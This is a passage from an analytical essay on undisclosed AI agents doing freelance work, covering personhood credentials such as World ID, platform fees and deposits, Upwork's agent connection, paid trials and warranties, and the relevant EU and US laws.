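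A credential also can't show who uses an account after sign-up, which is the same weakness that makes account rental possible. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to emerge if one credential can open many accounts. People would verify themselves and hand the accounts to AI, much as some are already paid a fraction of a cent to solve CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep bots out) for bots. Limiting each person to one account wouldn't stop them from lending it. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a site may have trouble noticing this, and suggest looking for signs such as activity at all hours. They argue that the limit still reduces the damage, since a fraudster with one verified dating profile can deceive fewer people than one with many. The limit would restrict an operator with one freelance account in the same way, but it wouldn't help a survey researcher if a hundred different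 people each let an agent answer.

### How far has World ID got?

The largest such system is World ID. A device called the Orb scans a person's irises and checks that they haven't registered before. World ID had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024, and Fortune (2026) reports nearly 18 million verified people. That is about 0.2 percent of the world's population, so a labor platform that required World ID today would exclude almost all of its workers.

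The main partners listed in Worldcoin Foundation's *The New World ID* (2026) are Docusign, Okta, Tinder, Vercel and Zoom. None is a labor platform, so there is no direct evidence yet of how World ID would affect freelance work. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), each company decides what level of verification it requires, so a World ID badge on a freelancer's profile would mean little unless clients knew which level the platform had chosen.

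One of the new features, a check for Zoom meetings, could make it harder to lend an account. According to SecurityBrief, it compares the current video frame with a new selfie and with an image that the Orb signed when the person enrolled. A client could use it to check that the person on a call is the one who enrolled. But the owner of a lent account can join the call themselves and still leave the translation to an agent.

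Enrollment has problems too. DL News reported that hustlers had gamed the scanning stations by exploiting homeless people. World offered cryptocurrency tokens for a scan, so people who needed money had a reason to enroll even if they never intended to use the credential themselves. An operator looking for helpers would probably recruit from the same group.

People without documents could lose access to work. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that 850 million people have no official ID, and warn that refugees in particular may struggle to get or keep a credential. Issuers could accept other evidence, such as iris scans, but some people object to those more strongly than to showing a passport, and several governments have restricted Worldcoin's collection of data. A hostile government could also deny credentials to its critics. A platform that used credentials only to award a badge would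 let people without credentials keep working, but it would also let in the operators it was trying to keep out.

Some advocates of these credentials also have a stake in them. Two of the proposal's three corresponding authors worked at OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, cofounded the company behind World ID. The paper thanks Sandro Herbig, who worked at that company, for contributing to the proposal's ideas, but says it endorses no particular system.

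### Making accounts cost money

A platform can also charge for proposals, require deposits or delay payouts. These measures make it more expensive to run many accounts, and the platform can use them without knowing who or what does the work.

Upwork freelancers already spend Connects on proposals, and using an agent doesn't exempt them. Upwork says its ChatGPT app shows the cost of a proposal before the user confirms it. Such fees discourage people from using agents to apply for every job, but they also add up for those who apply themselves. The average job on Freelancer.com drew 63 applications after ChatGPT's release, so even if every job led to a hire, the average applicant would need 63 proposals to win one. At 50 cents each, they would cost $31.50. A newcomer who won half as often would spend $63 per job won, more than a $50 job pays. The platform could refund the fee when a client replies,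 but this would also reward the use of agents, which are good at writing proposals that get replies.

If each account had to put down a $100 deposit, which a cheat would forfeit, an operator with a hundred accounts would have $10,000 at risk. But a newcomer who makes a $10 profit on each of the first ten jobs, as in the earlier example, would need all of that profit to cover the deposit. The platform could instead build up the deposit by keeping part of each payment. That would be easier on people without savings, but new accounts would have almost nothing to lose.

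Adler and colleagues are skeptical of payments as a defense for similar reasons. They point out that fees burden poorer users most and don't stop the most profitable kinds of abuse. Requiring a credit card without charging it excludes people who can't get one, while cheats can use virtual cards.

Platforms could delay payouts to counter operators who take many jobs at once and collect the money before any bad reviews arrive. Fifteen bad translations at $200 each bring in $3,000. If the platform held the money for two weeks after approval, it could stop the remaining payments when the first complaints came in. However, a freelancer who earns $500 a week would always be waiting for $1,000, which is hard on anyone who has to pay rent. A fairer rule would delay payouts only when an account suddenly takes on far more work than usual. It would affect some growing agencies, but very few people who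 work alone.

### What Upwork lets a connected agent do

Platforms could also allow AI workers openly and give them records of their own. Upwork has gone part of the way. In June 2026 it published terms for an invitation-only test in which users could connect AI agents to their accounts through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for linking AI tools to outside services. ConductAtlas' *Upwork Privacy Policy* (2026) and its record of the terms of service describe three levels of permission:

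| Level | What the agent may do | What the user must do |
|---|---|---|
| Read | Search jobs, view profiles and other information, prepare drafts | Nothing for each action |
| Draft and confirm | Submit proposals, send messages, post jobs | Approve each action first |
| Binding | Nothing by itself | Log in to Upwork to sign contracts or move money |

Every proposal, message, job post or invitation from an agent had to carry a standard label that users could not remove or hide. Users could not present the agent's content as human-made, and they were responsible for everything it did as if they had done it themselves. ConductAtlas quotes a clause that capped Upwork's own total liability to a user of the test at $10. ConductAtlas found that a revised version in July changed the layout but not the substance.

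On August 10, Upwork (2026) opened the connection to every client and freelancer at no extra charge. A freelancer's agent can now find suitable jobs, write proposals and submit finished work. Upwork's instructions for using Anthropic's Claude keep the main limits. Claude drafts most actions for the user to approve, and only the user can accept an offer or approve a milestone payment, on Upwork's website. But neither the instructions nor the announcement mentions the label. The test terms applied only until users accepted replacement terms, so it isn't clear whether the label is still mandatory.

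Even with the label, this system does little to expose an undisclosed AI worker. A translator who runs an agent on another computer and uploads the German manual by hand never uses the connection. The label also applies to individual messages, so the account's record still mixes jobs done by a person with jobs done by an agent. Labels might also lose much of their meaning if they appeared on every text that AI helped to write, because honest translators would have them on their proposals too. Upwork's own assistant, Uma, helps freelancers write proposals, and Eurofound reports that it also interviews candidates and reviews proposals for clients.

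The requirement that a person approve each action helps against an agent without an operator, because nobody would be there to accept an offer. It is a weak limit on an operator, because approving an offer takes seconds and one person could do it for many accounts.

The new connection may also make a good score more valuable. When a client asks Claude to find freelancers, Claude shows at most ten, chosen from public profiles with strong signals such as a Job Success Score of 90 percent or higher. An operator who uses fake contracts to keep an account just above 90 percent could appear on a list of ten instead of competing with fifty other bidders. Upwork says it hasn't individually vetted the freelancers on the list, but a client may take a short list as a recommendation.

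### Why would an operator declare its AI workers?

A proper AI account would show who is responsible for it and, as suggested earlier, tie its ratings to one version of the agent and one kind of work. The platform would have to pay to build this system, but operators would probably lose more, because clients might pay them less.

Nobody seems to have measured this price difference on a freelance platform, but there are reasons to expect one. Hwang and colleagues cite reviews of research in which an AI label changed how credible and likable people found identical content. They also cite evidence that people penalize novices more than established professionals for using AI, which suggests that the penalty would be largest for a new AI account. A client who knows an agent does the work can also compare the price with the cost of running the agent directly. If running it costs $20, few clients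 will pay $200 unless the operator adds something, such as careful checking.

Suppose an undisclosed AI worker can charge h for a job and a declared one can charge d. If the operator has a chance q of being caught on each hidden job and would lose L, declaring pays when

h − d < qL + R

R is what the operator saves by not renting an account in someone else's name. Suppose the hidden worker charges $200 and the declared one $120. The table shows how likely discovery must be before declaring the worker is more profitable than hiding it, using the losses from the earlier example and a rent of 20 percent, or $40 a job.

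| What the operator loses if caught | Chance needed with its own account | Chance needed with a rented account |
|---|---|---|
| $269, because it has to rebuild a record | 30% | 15% |
| $1,960, because it can never return | 4% | 2% |

Satisfied clients rarely investigate, so a 15 or 30 percent chance of discovery on every job seems unrealistic. Even 2 or 4 percent would be hard to reach when the agent does good work. A platform could make declaring more attractive by letting one operator openly run many agents, which removes the need to rent accounts. It could also charge lower fees on declared AI work.

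Adler and colleagues mention an economic argument that honesty can spread without penalties. Trustworthy people who can prove a favorable fact about themselves will do so, which makes everyone who stays silent look suspicious. This could work for the claim that a real person stands behind an agent, which a personhood credential can prove. It works less well for a translator's claim that she wrote every sentence herself, because she has no comparable way to prove it. Clients therefore learn little from a missing AI label on her proposal.

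Freelancers who just haven't thought to mention AI are easier to influence. Of the 41 whom Hwang and colleagues interviewed, 16 disclosed AI use only if a client asked, 5 disclosed it from the start and 3 avoided disclosing it. In a later survey, freelancers were more willing to disclose AI use when the client's policy encouraged it. Many saw a ban as a reason to stay silent, because disclosure would confirm that they had broken it. So a client who bans AI may learn less about how the work was done than one who allows it.

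Hwang and colleagues suggest that platforms offer clients ready-made policies with concrete examples, and a "disclosure ladder" that requires freelancers to disclose more as AI does more of the work. A freelancer wouldn't have to report a spelling check but would describe the process if AI wrote much of the text. Fully automated work could require advance approval or an audit. These measures cost little and would prevent many misunderstandings, but operators who set out to deceive clients will ignore them. The survey also measured what freelancers said they would do, which may differ from what they actually do.

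### Judging the work instead of the worker

If the client can tell good work from bad, it matters much less who or what produced it. The simplest way to tell is a paid trial. The manufacturer could pay three translators $20 each to translate two pages of the manual, then hire the best one. A trial shows work on the actual job, so it replaces some of the information that proposals used to contain.

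A single trial can expose a hopeless bidder but not a moderately unreliable one. Suppose half the bidders succeed on 95 percent of jobs and the other half on 70 percent. A bidder who passes one trial has a 58 percent chance of belonging to the better half, and one who passes three has a 71 percent chance. An operator could also use its best model, or a human translator, for the trial and something cheaper for the rest. Splitting the job into small milestones and checking each one makes such a switch harder but takes more of the client's time.

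An acceptance test sets out in advance what the finished work has to do. It suits software that must handle a list of cases, or a database in which no entry may be missing. If the work fails the test, a good reputation or a convincing persona doesn't help the seller. But the test covers only what the client thought to include. For the manual, the manufacturer would need a second translator to check the German, and that translator might also be a hidden AI worker. If both used the same model, the second could miss the errors the first had made.

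A warranty can help with errors that come to light later. Suppose the translator promises to refund the full $200 if a serious error appears within 90 days. A translator with a 5 percent chance of such an error expects to lose $10 a job, while one with a 30 percent chance expects to lose $60. Because the promise costs better translators less, it is informative in the way a carefully written proposal once was. An AI tool can write the promise for anyone, but a translator who makes many errors will still expect to pay more in refunds.

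But the client has to be able to collect the refund, and an operator who plans to disappear can promise anything. If the platform held the full payment for 90 days, the promise would be credible, but honest freelancers would have to wait too. If it held only 20 percent, they would wait for just $40, but the difference in expected cost between the good and the bad translator would shrink from $50 to $10. The platform could also insure the work. If 15 percent of translations led to a refund, insurance would cost about $30 a job before administration, and careful translators would subsidize careless ones unless the price depended on their records. Someone would also have to settle disputes, because clients could invent errors to get their money back.

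These methods work best when checking the work takes much less effort than doing it. They can make it irrelevant who produced a logo, a sound effect or a program with good tests. It is less clear that they can do this for the manual, because its worst errors may be discovered only when somebody gets hurt, and a $200 refund would be little compensation for an injury.

AI agents can't replace a human where the client is buying human opinions or experience. A survey researcher has no acceptance test for whether an opinion is real, and neither does a developer who wants to know which of two chatbot answers people prefer. Testing the finished work also can't show whether somebody sent confidential files to an AI company. And where the law requires a licensed professional to approve something, such as building plans, good drawings from an agent aren't enough.

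### What the law covers

Upwork leaves legal questions about AI largely to its users. A clause in ConductAtlas' *AI Agent Compliance with Laws* requires them to obey all applicable laws, including those on AI systems. Several laws look relevant to a hidden AI freelancer, but most cover only part of the problem.

| Law | Main rule | Start | Does it cover a hidden AI freelancer? |
|---|---|---|---|
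| EU AI Act | People must learn that they are interacting with an AI system | August 2, 2026 | Possibly, if the agent talks to the client directly |
| California's bot law | A bot may not hide what it is in order to deceive someone into a sale | July 1, 2019 | Possibly, if the account runs almost by itself |
| US rule on fake reviews | Businesses may not create or buy reviews from people who don't exist | October 21, 2024 | Not the hidden work, but probably fake reviews of it |
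| EU Platform Work Directive | Platforms must treat workers fairly when software manages them | National laws due December 2, 2026 | No, it regulates the platforms |

The AI Act requires the provider of an AI system, usually the company that develops it, to design the system so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. This duty could apply if an agent negotiates with the manufacturer by itself, and an operator who built the agent might count as its provider. But if a translator copies the agent's words into her own messages, the manufacturer is interacting with a person, and the finished manual isn't an interaction. Another part of the Act requires businesses that use AI to disclose AI-generated texts only if they are published to inform the public on matters of public interest. Instructions for a machine are unlikely to qualify.

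The Act also requires makers of generative AI to mark its output so that software can recognize it as AI-generated. This may expose careless freelancers, but Adler and colleagues point out that people can alter AI output to avoid detection.

California's law comes closest to describing an undisclosed AI worker. It applies to an automated account that misleads someone in California about being artificial, to deceive them about the content of the communication and get them to buy something. An agent that poses as an experienced human translator to win a job could fit. However, the law defines a bot as an account whose actions are all or nearly all automatic, so an operator who approves every proposal might escape it. The law also covers only websites with at least 10 million US visitors a month, which excludes smaller labor platforms.

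The federal rule on fake reviews is useful against an operator who builds a record through fake contracts. The US Federal Trade Commission can seek more than $50,000 for each violation, so twenty reviews that cost $200 in platform fees could in theory lead to penalties of over $1 million. A court would first have to accept that a business client's rating on a labor platform counts as a consumer review. The agency would also have to find the operator, who may be abroad and using somebody else's name. The rule doesn't help when a client gives five stars to work that an agent secretly did, because the client is real and the rating is honest.

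General rules against fraud and deception may apply more broadly than any of these laws. A freelancer who promises in writing to translate without AI and then has an AI agent translate the manual has broken the contract and probably misled the client. But few clients will sue over $200, and a freelancer who never mentioned AI has made no false statement about it.

### How the Platform Work Directive limits the remedies

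The EU's Platform Work Directive, which protects people who work through platforms, may restrict how platforms search for hidden AI workers. It applies to work done in the EU and takes effect through national laws that member states had to pass by December 2, 2026. It might not cover platforms such as Upwork, which could argue that they only connect clients and freelancers and don't organize the work.

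Where it does apply, a person must make any decision to suspend or close an account, even if software flagged the account first. The worker is entitled to written reasons and can ask for a review. Both employees and self-employed people have these rights, which cost the platform money but protect freelancers whom a detector has wrongly flagged.

The directive also forbids platforms from identifying a worker by comparing their face with a database of many people's faces. A platform may still compare a selfie with the same person's earlier photo, if the check is otherwise lawful. This would allow repeat checks like Prolific's but might rule out searching all accounts for one face, an obvious way to find someone who has opened several.

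Strict measures against AI could also make freelance platforms look more like employers. Under the directive, the law presumes that people are employees if the facts show that the platform directs and controls their work. Taking screenshots, tracking typing and forbidding freelancers to pass work to anyone else all make a platform look more controlling. Platforms therefore have a financial reason not to check too closely who does the work or whether AI does it.

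### A duty to answer when asked

Lawmakers could close part of the gap by requiring anyone who sells work online to answer truthfully when a client asks whether AI did it. Utah has a similar rule for consumer sales, though it probably wouldn't help a manufacturer buying a translation. A duty to answer would be easier on freelancers than a duty to report every use of AI, and it would suit those who already disclose when asked. Hiding the use of AI from a client who had asked would clearly be a lie, which would make it easier for the client to get a refund or have the freelancer's account closed.

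Such a duty would do little by itself against an operator who is willing to lie, and it might not tell the client who was responsible. Adler and colleagues note that US bot-disclosure bills from 2023, which hadn't become law when they wrote, would have required people to disclose that they were using AI but not to identify themselves. A client with a faulty manual needs to know both, so the duty would work best if the platform also had to keep the name of a person or company it could hold responsible for each account.
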